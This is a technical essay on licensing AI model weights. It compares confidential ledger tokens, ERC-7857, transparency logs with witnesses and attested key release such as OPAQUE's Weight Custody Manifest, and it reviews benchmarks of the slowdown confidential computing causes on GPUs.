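The checker has kept its key secret, so it can conclude that the account received the licence. Nobody else can be sure, because the checker could have used that key to make an identical proof. So a client who wanted to sell the site's licensing details to a rival would have no convincing evidence to offer.

Tying the account to the site instead of a chip also helps when hardware fails. A part's licence should end when the part is scrapped, but a bank that replaces a broken processor partway through a one-year model licence is still entitled to the remaining months. The new processor can sign a new statement for the same account. But two working machines could also sign statements for one account, so somebody has to make sure that only one is active.

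### Tokens that never expire

A licence for a part lasts as long as the part, whereas a licence for weights is closer to a rental. Engelmann and colleagues suggest an optional age attribute for tokens, but it counts transfers rather than time. The age goes up by one with each transaction, so the owner can see how many intermediaries have held the token. It does not change while the token sits in a site's account, even for ten years.

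The simplest way to add an end date is to include the licence terms in the token type:

L = H('licence' || digest || terms || s)

Anyone who has the terms and the salt can check that they match L and see whether the end date has passed. *AME* (2026), a proposal for sharing revenue among contributors to AI-generated work, has one token for owning a model and another for using it. The usage token records the type of authorisation and how long it lasts. This separation would suit Amazon's AI Factories, where host and customer hold different rights. But *AME* uses ERC-721, the standard Ethereum format for unique tokens, so anyone can look up who holds each token.

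Recording a licence's end date on a ledger does not stop a machine from running the weights after that date. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that the chip itself enforces. A cryptographic key unlocks the chip for a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another licence. This limits computation rather than copies, and it applies whichever model the chip is running, so a site could hold a valid chip licence and still run weights it had no permission to use.

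### Three sites for one year

Suppose a developer licenses a model to sites in Istanbul, Recife and Oslo for 2027. Each site may run one copy and may fine-tune it if the developer approves the result. The Recife site closes at the end of June, and the Oslo site switches to a fine-tuned version in September.

The developer uses salted types that include the licence terms. It also creates a withdrawal token, which cancels the licence in any account that receives it, and tells the sites and their checkers how to recognise it. Each site has a receive-only account based on its own secret. If payment takes place elsewhere, the full record has eight entries:

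| Date | Entry | Visible to everyone | Who can read the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Developer registers the licence type and receives 3 tokens | The type, as a meaningless number | Developer. The sites can match the number to their file and terms but cannot see the supply. |
| December 2026 | Developer registers the withdrawal type and receives 3 tokens | Another number | Developer. Sites and checkers know what the type means. |
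| 1 January | 1 licence to Istanbul, 2 back to the developer as change | Two new outputs | Developer. Istanbul sees its own token. |
| 1 January | 1 licence to Recife, 1 back as change | Two new outputs | Developer. Recife sees its own token. |
| 1 January | 1 licence to Oslo, no change | One new output | Developer. Oslo sees its own token. |
| 30 June | 1 withdrawal to Recife, 2 back as change | Two new outputs | Developer. Recife sees its own token. |
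| September | Developer registers a licence type for Oslo's fine-tuned model and receives 1 token | A third number | Developer. Oslo can match it to the new file. |
| September | 1 new licence and 1 withdrawal to Oslo, 1 withdrawal back as change | Three new outputs | Developer. Oslo sees its own two tokens. |

Everyone can also see when each entry was made and, for a transfer, the group of possible sources for each input. A regulator can read only what the developer or a site discloses to it.

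A competitor learns little from this record, but the transfer to Oslo has only one output, which suggests that the sender has just used up its tokens. In the published procedure, a sender creates a change output only if some tokens are left. The developer could avoid revealing this by adding a change output worth zero.

The developer puts Oslo's new licence and the cancellation of its old one in the same transaction because, as Engelmann and colleagues warn, two transfers sent at almost the same moment can arrive in either order. If the developer sent them separately, Oslo might briefly have two licences or none. The developer also has to trust what Oslo says about where the fine-tuned model came from. Oslo can send the developer a digest of the model without sending the file, but the digest alone does not show that the new model was derived from the old one.

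Recife's licence token stays in its account after the site closes. The developer cannot reuse it for a new site and would have to register another token type, because it issued only three tokens of this one. The tokens also remain on the ledger unchanged when the licences expire on 31 December, so only somebody who knows the terms can tell that they have expired.

A more serious problem arises if Recife secretly keeps its copy running in July. It can truthfully prove to a client that its account received a licence and not mention the withdrawal. Anyone who reads the tag on an ordinary part sees all its tokens, including any revocation. The proof for sensitive parts shows one chosen token and hides the rest, so the owner can also hide a revocation. Recife could give its clients the view key, but they could then follow the account permanently.

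Monthly licences would work better. Each token could be valid for a month from the time recorded on the ledger, and the developer would stop sending tokens to a site when it closed. Recife would then have no current licence by August at the latest, and the developer would not need withdrawal tokens. The example would take 30 monthly transfers instead of the five in the table, still a trivial load for the ledger. A site that hides its token among other outputs in a proof would have to choose outputs from the same month, or the client could not tell whether the licence was current.

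### ERC-7857 and encrypted agents

The parts system lets anyone with a licence download the design file and does not control who can open it. *ERC-7857* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an Ethereum standard for tokens that represent AI agents, deals with delivery more directly. It defines a token whose private data can include a model, its memory and a description of its character. The encrypted data is stored outside the blockchain, and the token contains a hash of it.

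The standard was still under review in December 2025. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists it as final, a status that only two of 13 standards aimed at AI agents had reached.

Selling a token also requires giving the buyer access to the data:

1. A prover decrypts the data, encrypts it again under a new key and hashes the new encrypted file. It then seals the new key so that only the buyer can open it.
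2. The buyer signs the old and new hashes to confirm that the new file is available in storage.
3. The seller submits the proofs to a smart contract, which checks them and compares the old hash with the one in the token.
4. The contract makes the buyer the owner, replaces the old hash with the new one and publishes the sealed key.

The standard calls the source of the proof an oracle. It can be a trusted execution environment, which handles the keys internally and signs a statement that it re-encrypted the data correctly. The seller can instead produce a zero-knowledge proof, but then the seller chooses the new key and so knows it. Wu and colleagues warn that the buyer must encrypt the data again with a different key at the next update, or the seller will be able to read the update.

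Xia and colleagues rate the standard highly for verifiability because it supports both zero-knowledge proofs and hardware proofs. But the sample code published with it rejects every zero-knowledge proof, because nobody has written the code to check them yet. That leaves only hardware proofs, which they point out depend on the manufacturer being honest.

The sample code would also make a poor licence register. It includes a plain transfer function that changes the owner without re-encrypting anything, so the buyer gets the token but the seller keeps the only working key. Anyone the seller authorised to use the agent stays authorised after a sale. An owner can replace the data hash with any other without proof, which is convenient after fine-tuning but would let a customer turn a licence for one model into a licence for another. Owners can also clone a token for someone else, who can clone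 it again, with no limit on the total. A developer would have to restrict all these functions before using the code to count copies.

ERC-7857 keeps the agent's data private, but anyone can see who owns a token, who is authorised to use it, which token it was cloned from, its hashes and their descriptions, and the sealed keys. If the developer in the example had cloned its token for Istanbul, Recife and Oslo, a competitor could have counted the customers and watched their accounts. The standard is more private than an unsalted type in the parts system in one respect, because its hashes are computed from the encrypted file, so somebody with a leaked, decrypted copy cannot match it to a token.

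A past holder can keep access to the weights after they are re-encrypted. An owner who has opened the sealed key can decrypt the weights and save them before selling the token, and the old key still opens any saved copy of the old encrypted file. Nobody can prove that the seller deleted the data, even though the proof shows that the buyer received it. This is the main weakness for a developer whose customer's licence has just ended.

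ERC-7857 also lets an owner authorise somebody to use the agent without handing over its data. The user sends requests to a "Sealed Executor", which checks the user's signature, runs the agent privately and returns the answer. Wu and colleagues call the executor crucial but leave its design outside the standard. They suggest it could be a trusted party, a trusted execution environment or a system that computes on encrypted data.

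## Public blockchain, transparency log or private database

The 2021 parts system and ERC-7857 both use a blockchain, but a licence register can take other forms. A developer could keep its licences in an ordinary database on its own servers, which is fast, cheap and private. Or it could use a transparency log, an append-only record that one operator keeps and outsiders can check.

A private database is least reliable as evidence in a dispute. Suppose the Recife site misuses its copy in July, and the developer then notices that it forgot to withdraw the licence when the site closed in June. An administrator can add the withdrawal with a June date, and a regulator who checks the database later will see a licence that appears to have been withdrawn on time. Backups might expose the change, but only if the regulator can trust whoever keeps them.

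### What consensus adds and what it costs

If licences can change hands, the register also has to prevent double spending, where a holder passes the same token to two buyers. Suppose a reseller with one licence signs it over to a bank in Istanbul and a company in Oslo within the same second. Both signatures are valid and neither buyer can tell that the other exists, so somebody has to decide which transfer came first.

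If two transfers of the same token conflict, the operator of a private database decides which one counts. On a blockchain, many independently run computers follow a consensus protocol to agree on one order of events, then accept the first transfer and reject the second. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two fields can serve each other, compares a blockchain to a public bulletin board. Everyone sees the same final record, and valid entries eventually appear on it even if some of the computers try to block them.

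A public blockchain replaces trust in an operator with trust in a large group. On Ethereum, participants put down deposits, known as stake, to vote on the order of transactions. Edgington, writing on the Ethereum Foundation's consensus site, explains that only one final history can exist if attackers hold less than a third of the stake. With more than that, they could finalise two conflicting histories, but they would lose at least a third of all staked ether, almost 13 million ETH when he wrote.

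Ethereum's voting computers take about 16 minutes on average to agree on a final entry, which is fine for a monthly licence but far too slow for approving individual requests to a model. Allen and colleagues add that each of these computers has to repeat every calculation, which is why users pay fees. Storage is a minor problem for weight licences. If 10,000 sites renewed monthly, at the 5 kB per transaction that Engelmann and colleagues assume, the ledger would grow by 600 MB a year.

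Nobody can delete an entry from a public ledger, so an entry that relates to a person may conflict with data-protection law. Everyone can also see when each transfer took place, even if the transfer is confidential. Competitors can therefore learn something from a burst of transfers an hour after a product launch, unless the developer sends its transfers on a fixed schedule.

### How a transparency log works

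The best-known transparency logs belong to Certificate Transparency, a system for catching false website certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website, and hundreds of certificate authorities can issue one. The major browsers expect authorities to record their certificates in public logs, so that website owners can spot any they never requested. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies version 2 of the system, notes that the same method could log any kind of data.

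A log summarises all its records in a single hash by means of a Merkle tree. For seven licence records, the operator builds the tree as follows:

1. Hash each record, which gives h1 to h7.
2. Hash neighbouring pairs, so that h12 = H(h1 || h2), and do the same for h34 and h56. The last hash, h7, has no partner and moves up unchanged.
3. Pair the results again: h1234 = H(h12 || h34) and h567 = H(h56 || h7).
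4. Hash the last pair to get the root, H(h1234 || h567).

The full specification also requires one byte in front of each record and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as a record.

Changing any record changes the root. The operator signs the root together with the time and the number of records, and publishes the result as a signed tree head. The signature commits the operator to that exact list of records.

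An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. Suppose Oslo's licence is record 4 of 7. The operator sends Oslo the hashes h3, h12 and h567. Oslo hashes its own record to get h4, combines it with h3 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h567 to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the licence is in the log. Oslo learns nothing about the other six licences except the three hashes it was sent.

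Doubling the number of records adds one hash to an inclusion proof. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a proof among a billion records needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A list of all the record hashes would take 32 GB.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added records since an earlier date. If Oslo saved the root when the log had four records, it holds h1234. The operator now sends h567, and Oslo checks that H(h1234 || h567) equals the new root. If the developer had rewritten record 2, this check would fail. The developer could still add Recife's withdrawal at the end with a false June date, but anyone with a tree head from early July could show that the entry was added later.

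Logs can be slower than blockchains. The operator usually answers a submission with a signed promise to include the record, typically within 24 hours in Certificate Transparency. If the record never appears, the promise is evidence against the operator.

A transparency log can leak information about confidential licences. The developer can log commitments instead of readable terms, but each tree head still includes the number of records in the log. If the log served only one developer, a competitor could track its growth, so the developer would have to add dummy entries or share the log with others. Anyone who requests an inclusion proof also reveals to the operator which record they are interested in. A site can avoid this by storing the proof and giving it to its clients with the licence.

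### Catching an operator with two histories

A dishonest operator can keep two trees, and show Istanbul one that contains the bank's licence and the regulator one that does not. Each would receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs for its version. Laurie and colleagues concede that their checks cannot stop this, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

The bank and the regulator can detect the deception by comparing tree heads. If two heads have the same number of records but different roots, the operator's signatures prove the misconduct to anyone. If the number of records differs, the bank and the regulator can ask the operator for a consistency proof, which it cannot produce.

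It is difficult to get people to compare what the operator has shown them. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) reports that existing designs rely on a trusted bulletin board, a blockchain or gossip, in which participants exchange what they have been shown. *Fortress* instead uses the contacts that users already have, such as friends on a messaging service. This would suit confidential licences poorly, because one customer may not know who the others are.

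Even on the web, where researchers proposed gossip for Certificate Transparency, nobody has standardised or deployed it, according to *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026). Browsers typically require signed promises from two logs, but the certificate authority chooses which ones. *CTng* proposes that a group of monitors check the logs and jointly sign the result. Its prototype supports 32 monitors, of which up to eight can be dishonest.

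A lighter option is to have independent witnesses sign a tree head after checking that it is consistent with the last one they saw. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but several are needed to show that everyone sees the same log. It reports that trusted custodians hold 15 witness devices. Large companies also check one another. For example, Cloudflare audits the log of encryption keys that WhatsApp keeps for its users, as Galicer, Meunier and Lewi describe in *Auditing Key Transparency*.

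Witnesses suit confidential licensing well because they need only hashes and never examine the records. The host, the bank's supervisor and a foreign regulator could all witness one log without learning any licence terms.

Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used an automated proof tool to work out whom each Certificate Transparency check can justly blame. Gossip, which compares tree heads, exposes a log operator that shows two histories, but it does not reveal whether a certificate authority also cheated, because nobody has passed on the certificate itself. Auditing can expose both the operator and the authority. For users who have opted in, Chrome sends a random sample of certificates to a Google monitor, which looks for them in the logs.

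If an auditor checks each item independently with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of n missing items is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the three-site example, if an operator left out all 30 monthly licences, an auditor who checked each with a probability of 10% would have a 96% chance of catching at least one omission. If only one licence were missing, the chance would be 10%.

### Aegon's ledger for web content

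Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan (2026), in *Aegon*, apply this kind of log to a neighbouring problem, the licensing of web content to AI systems. A broker stands between publishers and AI companies:

1. The AI company asks the broker for a licence to a particular page.
2. The broker issues a signed token stating what the company may fetch, for how long, and whether it may train a model on it. The broker also records the transaction in its ledger.
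3. The publisher checks the signature with a stored copy of the broker's public key and delivers the page, without having to contact the broker.
4. The publisher hashes what it delivered and adds the hash to the ledger.

The ledger is an ordinary database whose rows the broker can write only once, with a Merkle tree built over those rows. By default, the broker fetches 5% of the licensed pages itself to check that publishers are reporting the right hashes.

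Aegon needs no consensus protocol to stop an AI company from using a single-use token twice. Each token has its own identifier and expires after five minutes, so the publisher only has to store the identifiers it has seen in the last five minutes. This works because only one publisher can accept each token, so the company can't reuse it with another.

Baskaran and colleagues argue that their ledger gives "the same verifiability without consensus overhead", at the speed of a database, and that Certificate Transparency has shown the approach works across the internet. The argument about overhead is convincing, but the claim of equal verifiability is too strong, given their own threat model. The broker holds the signing key, issues the tokens and keeps the ledger, and anyone who compromised it could corrupt all three. Auditors receive tree heads and inclusion proofs, but the design includes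 no witnesses or other means of detecting whether the broker shows different histories to different auditors. An AI company can also leave events out of its reports. Baskaran and colleagues acknowledge that the broker is a trusted third party and leave a distributed version to future work.

*Aegon* presents a reference design and a plan for evaluating it. Its figures are targets, such as issuing 95% of tokens in under 50 milliseconds at 100 requests a second, with measurements to follow in a later paper. The design is also less confidential than the parts system because using Pedersen commitments to hide transaction details is left for future work.

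### When a public chain is worth the cost

The case for a public blockchain is strongest when the parties cannot agree on an operator. An American company running a log could refuse to record a Turkish bank's licence, perhaps because its government ordered it to, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to trust an American rival with its records. No single company or state can easily keep a valid entry off a well-distributed blockchain.

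Resale strengthens the case for a public blockchain, because each buyer needs to know that the seller has not already sold the same token. A transparency log can partly meet this need. Google describes a log-backed map, which applies the operations in a log in order and keeps one current value for each key. If the key were a licence number and the value its current owner, an auditor with access to the entries could replay the log and check every transfer. But the operator would still decide which of two competing transfers came first, and a buyer might discover a double sale only after paying.

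Most weight licences do not work this way. When licences are non-transferable, the developer is already the only issuer. Everyone relies on its key to tell a real licence from a fake one, and on its cooperation to obtain the weights. The bank in Istanbul cannot sell its token, so it cannot spend it twice. Consensus also does little to restrain the developer, which can register the same weights again under a new salt and issue more licences. The main remaining danger is that the developer will rewrite its past records, and a log with independent witnesses deals with that at much lower cost than a blockchain.

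An operator could also combine the two by keeping the licences in a log and publishing only its tree heads on a blockchain. Publishing one tree head an hour would add 8,760 small entries a year. Everyone would see the same tree heads, and nobody could link an individual licence to a public transaction. For rival states that cannot agree on witnesses, this seems a better starting point than putting every licence on the chain. The operator could still refuse to record a licence, so parties who fear exclusion would need to be able to record their entries directly on the chain.

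### A permanent record of a false statement

None of these systems checks whether an entry was true when it was written. Allen and colleagues list the belief that blockchain records make AI trustworthy as a common misconception in the field. A record of where a model's training data came from does not prove that the data came from there. Even accurate knowledge of the data would not establish how the model behaves, because its behaviour also depends on the training procedure. There is also no generally effective method for finding a backdoor in finished weights.

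Similarly, a record that model X gave answer Z to question Y does not prove that anyone ran model X. Proving it requires trusted hardware or computationally intensive cryptography, and even then the answer could be harmful. Allen and colleagues see a use for publishing the hashes of open-weight models, because users can then confirm that their copy is unmodified. An entry for the Istanbul site, by contrast, shows only what the developer declared and when.

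| Property | Public blockchain | Transparency log | Private database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of entries | Many computers agree on it | Operator decides | Operator decides |
| Double spending | Network rejects the second transfer | Operator must reject it; auditors with access to the entries can check | Operator must reject it; outsiders cannot check |
| Changes to old entries | Infeasible without control of much of the network | Anyone with an earlier tree head can detect them | Outsiders may never notice |
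| Two histories | Consensus prevents them | Witnesses or comparison of tree heads can expose them | Outsiders cannot detect them |
| Refusal of valid entries | Difficult | Operator can refuse | Operator can refuse |
| Delay | About 16 minutes on Ethereum | Typically up to 24 hours in Certificate Transparency | Almost none |
| Storage | Many full copies | Operator's copy and any monitors' copies; proofs of about 1 kB | Operator's copy and backups |
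| Deletion | Not possible in practice | Detectable | Easy |
| Visible to the public, if the contents are hidden | Time of every transfer | Number of entries and time of each tree head | Nothing |
| Truth of entries | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved |

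## Releasing the decryption key only to approved hardware

A licence token can record that the Istanbul site may run one copy of a model until the end of January, but it cannot stop anyone there from copying the file or running it in February. Encryption can make both much harder. In attested key release, the developer ships the weights encrypted, and the site gets the decryption key only after its hardware has shown that it meets agreed conditions. The key goes straight to the protected software, so the site's staff never hold it. This avoids the main weakness of ERC-7857, where a seller who has opened a key can keep using it after the sale.

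### From encrypted file to running model

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the procedure for a developer that has spent millions on a specialised model and wants to license it to a customer with its own machines. At the Istanbul site, it could work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the site. It gives the key to a key broker, a service that decides who may have it, along with a policy listing the approved software and hardware.
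2. The site's serving software starts inside a trusted execution environment and asks for the key. The broker replies with a single-use random challenge.
3. The software creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a report containing the challenge, the temporary public key and a measurement, which is a hash of the software it has loaded. Any GPUs that the policy covers supply signed reports as well.
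4. The broker checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers' certificates, that nobody has revoked those certificates, that the challenge is the one it has just issued, and that the measurement is on the approved list.
5. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key and sends it to the site.
6. The software opens the weight key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

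The temporary keys prevent a relay attack, in which a dishonest operator forwards the challenge to an approved machine, returns that machine's genuine report and collects the weight key somewhere else. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) traces this way of tying a report to a secure channel back to Knauth and colleagues in 2018.

A measurement may cover less than the developer assumes. Confidential AI explains that a report usually covers only what a virtual machine loads when it starts. Customers' programs on its own system start later, so the company had to add a separate identity for each program. Without these identities, two different programs on one machine would produce the same report, and either could collect the other's key. In the company's licensing example, even the approved program gets no key if somebody starts it with different settings.

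The weights also arrive after launch, so the protected software has to hash them itself. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the software hashes the weights once when it starts, signs the hash and reuses it for every later answer. A broker or an auditor could compare such a hash with the weight digest associated with the site's licence type.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

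In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for this kind of exchange. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes WCM as a developer preview with a specification, a Python software kit and a public test suite. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Pogorelec's outlet that existing products protect the customer from the model, whereas "WCM protects the model from the customer".

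The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and sets out the release policy. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, also by Siddique, both the developer and the custodian that runs the key service sign it. The broker keeps a fixed reference to the manifest it is set to enforce, so that a site cannot substitute a more permissive policy, even one with a valid signature. The specification has not reached version 1.0.

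OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. It also reports that two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. The match is good evidence that the software builds consistently, but it does not test security.

The public tests and demo check much less than OPAQUE's own runs. Pogorelec reports that the public suite has 91 conformance cases, split into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover the manifest's signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models. All 91 pass, but they use synthetic certificates instead of the chip makers' real ones and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The public demo runs the broker and the serving software in a single ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder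 key.

Siddique ran a similar example for the Agentic AI Foundation article. The broker released the placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, reporting that the measurement was not on the accepted list. The article rightly calls the suite a self-test, not an independent certification. Anyone can therefore check that the reference code follows its own rules, but the claim that the exchange works on real chips rests on OPAQUE's account.

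### Where the ledger check fits

OPAQUE's published descriptions mention no ledger, but the broker could easily check one in step 4, after the hardware has passed and before it encrypts the weight key. Researchers have built something close to this for shared data. Kruger and Georg (2026), in *Verifiable Computation with Trusted Execution Environments and On-Chain Digital Rights Tokens*, let data owners sell the right to run one particular program on their combined records:

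1. An analyst buys a token tied to the hash of an approved program.
2. The analyst redeems the token on Solana, a public blockchain, and a smart contract destroys it.
3. An oracle, a service that reports ledger events to other software, passes the news and the program to a trusted execution environment.
4. The protected software hashes the program and compares the result with the ledger's record. Only then does it decrypt the data and run the program.

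This would be nearly the required check if the data were model weights. The prototype is a proof of concept on Solana's test network. It uses Intel processors without GPUs, relies on a single trusted oracle, and does not hide who redeems what.

In a confidential version, the broker could derive a new receive-only account from its challenge, as the parts software derives an account from a tag. Istanbul would send its January token there. The broker could calculate the account's view key and confirm that a token of the right type had arrived, and the ledger would reject any attempt to spend the same token at another launch. The public would see an ordinary transfer between hidden parties. Istanbul would have to keep its unused tokens in an ordinary account, since it cannot spend from a receive-only one. It could then sell a token to somebody else, so the broker would also have to check which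 site was asking for the key.

Requiring one token per launch would work badly for a server that crashes on 3 January, because restarting it would take another token. Kruger and Georg acknowledge that their prototype does not yet handle failures gracefully after a token is redeemed, and here a failed start could waste a month's licence. It would be more practical for one token to open a month-long lease, which the broker would let only one machine use at a time. The broker could then move the lease to a replacement machine. But the broker's own records, not the ledger, would prevent double use during the month.

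The broker also needs an up-to-date copy of the ledger. Whoever controls its network connection could hide a withdrawal token by holding back recent entries, but holding back entries cannot create a February licence that the developer never issued. This is another reason to prefer monthly licences to annual ones with withdrawals. If the broker's copy were too old to include the current month's licence, the broker would refuse to release the key.

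*Dstack* (2025) uses a ledger to control which software may receive secrets. Smart contracts list the approved versions of a program, and the key service releases secrets only to those versions. A developer that approved serving software this way could not quietly add a version that exports the weights, but competitors could see when it released updates.

If the developer runs the broker, it can look Istanbul up in its own customer database, and the ledger adds little. The check is more useful when an independent custodian holds the keys. The custodian could run the broker in a trusted execution environment and publish its code. Outsiders could then confirm that this broker releases a key only in exchange for a token. They still could not rule out other copies of the weight key, because the developer created it and can give it to anyone directly.

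### Renewing and withdrawing access

Under WCM, the serving software has to renew its permission at an agreed interval. If it misses a renewal, it must stop answering requests and wipe the weight key from memory. With daily renewals, the Recife site's secret copy would stop working within a day of the broker's first refusal, even if Recife's account still held a licence token.

A short renewal interval makes withdrawal faster but puts honest customers at greater risk of losing access. If Istanbul had to renew every six hours, a seven-hour network fault could leave the bank without its model. With a 30-day interval, the model would keep running through almost any fault, but a customer who had broken the rules could also keep using it for up to a month. The ledger token and the renewals can follow different schedules. A monthly token with daily renewals would put only twelve entries a year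 on the ledger for each site.

When a licence lapses, the developer relies on the approved software to clear the system's memory. In the Agentic AI Foundation article, Siddique cautions that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that a production system has done so. The site keeps the encrypted weight file but cannot use it without the decryption key.

Renewal is harder at a site with no network connection. AWS's AI Factories stay connected to a parent region, but a defence ministry might insist on complete isolation. A courier could then carry the broker's challenge into the building, bring the signed report out and take the encrypted key back in. The courier does not have to be trustworthy, because only the software that created the temporary keys can decrypt the delivered key. The broker stays outside and can still check the ledger and the lists of revoked certificates.

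The machine has to stay on throughout this exchange because the temporary private key exists only in its protected memory. If it also keeps the weight key only in memory, the courier has to return after every power cut. The machine could instead store an encrypted copy of the weight key on disk, but it would then need a tamper-resistant counter to stop the operator from restoring an old copy of the disk and reusing an expired licence.

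The developer can withdraw permission from an isolated machine only when the courier reaches it. Until then, the developer has to wait for the current permission to run out, which requires a clock the operator cannot turn back. *AttestLLM* (2025) shows how a device might check the model it is running. A trusted timer regularly starts a check on a few randomly chosen layers. If the layers lack the expected watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights, the device resets. If no answer arrives in time, it stops the application. *AttestLLM* uses the timer to recognise an authorised model, but a similar timer could count down a licence. If the timer ran only while the machine was on, it would measure operating time instead of calendar time, so a 30-day licence would allow 720 hours of operation.

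### Keys tied to a single device

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a simpler arrangement for personal computers and office workstations. Its "license token" is a file, not a ledger entry. When the owner registers a device, the device's security hardware produces an attestation report. The developer's server checks the report and returns a file containing the weight key, encrypted so that only that device can open it. Another computer with copies of the weights and the file can't decrypt the weights.

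| | Weight Custody Manifest | Vinjam and Narukulla's licence file |
|---|---|---|
| Key goes to | One running copy of approved software | One device |
| Software approval | Measurement must be on the signed list | No list of approved serving software described |
| Renewal | Required at an agreed interval | None described |
| Withdrawal | Software stops and wipes the key after a lapse | None described |
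| Use without a network | Until the next renewal is due | No limit described |
| Broken hardware | Replacement can request the key | Developer has to issue a new file |

A permanent file suits a one-time purchase, but the three-site licences end after a year and the developer may need to withdraw them sooner. The proposal also accepts a TPM, a small security chip in many computers, as the trusted hardware. A TPM can protect a key, but it does not isolate the program that later uses the weights, so an owner with full control of the operating system could copy the decrypted weights from memory.

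*Tessera* (2026), a design for AI chips in small devices, closes part of this gap. The developer encrypts the weight key together with the hash of an approved application, using a public key whose matching private key the manufacturer has built into the chip. The chip's secure area checks this hash against the requesting application's hash before it allows the weight key to be used, and it never writes the weight key to shared memory.

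MLCapsule, formally published in 2021, is a clear forerunner of the hardware-bound licensing of weights that Vinjam and Narukulla describe as new, to their knowledge. It ran a provider's model in an isolated part of the user's device, kept the user's inputs local and controlled access to the model. Vinjam has applied for US patents on several components of their wider proposal, which might complicate its adoption as an open standard.

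### How much protected execution slows a model

Customers would switch protection off if it halved a machine's output. Recent measurements suggest that the loss can be much smaller, although it varies widely with the software.

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Meta's Llama2 models on ordinary Intel server processors with two kinds of protection. SGX isolates a single program, while TDX isolates a whole virtual machine. Both usually reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased delay by less than 20%. The slowdown grew sharply when a model needed two processors, because the link between them encrypts all traffic and the protection software places data poorly in memory. With TDX on two processors, the 70-billion-parameter model no longer generated text as fast as a typical person reads. Intel provided hardware and additional support for this work.

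Frontier models need GPUs, usually several. Two studies tested Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used a server with eight B200s, and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested the newer B300 among others. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Both companies have a commercial interest in confidential computing.

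| Study | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor, SGX | Llama2 | About 5–6% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor, TDX | Llama2 | About 6–11% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Two Intel processors, TDX | Llama2 | 12–24% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama2 7B | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
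| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | Under 1% in most tests |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | In-house models of about 40B | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, limited request rate | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.1% |
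| Yin and Wang | B300, heavy load | Qwen3.6-27B | 13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, heavy load | Gemma-4-26B | 28% |

The GPU's calculations run at almost full speed. In Yin and Wang's tests, matrix multiplication on a B300 reached 99.8% of its normal rate. The delay comes from moving data between the processor and the GPU, because every transfer has to pass through an encrypted staging area and transfers that normally overlap have to wait for one another. Changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of the lost throughput for Qwen3.6-27B. The remaining delay is more noticeable on faster GPUs. The same workload lost about 10% on a cheaper Blackwell card and about 26% on the B300.

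A system with several GPUs must also protect the links between them. Chrapek and colleagues note that the H100 left these links unprotected, so a secure system had to send data through the CPU instead of directly between GPUs. Blackwell encrypts the links, which reduces their bandwidth by roughly 10% to 18% in Asad and Grunseid's measurements. The effect on the finished service is smaller because the GPUs spend only part of their time exchanging data. It reached about 14% when the model gave short replies and almost disappeared with very long inputs. The training figure is relevant to a customer like Oslo that fine-tunes its model on site.

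Loading the weights can take several minutes. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B onto a protected B300 with standard software, which they cut to 8.4 seconds by using several transfer channels at once. A site has to reload the weights whenever it restarts after a crash or a missed renewal.

Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, whereas Asad and Grunseid repeated their main test five times with each setting. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) examines how much spare capacity an operator should reserve on a single H100 to offset the lost performance. For a well-configured site, losing a few per cent of performance seems a reasonable trade for control over weights that were very expensive to train.

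### What the developer still has to trust

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of the protection but did not test whether it works. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of an attestation depends on the hardware design, an up-to-date list of approved software and the chip maker's own attestation service. For the Istanbul site, this means trusting all three.

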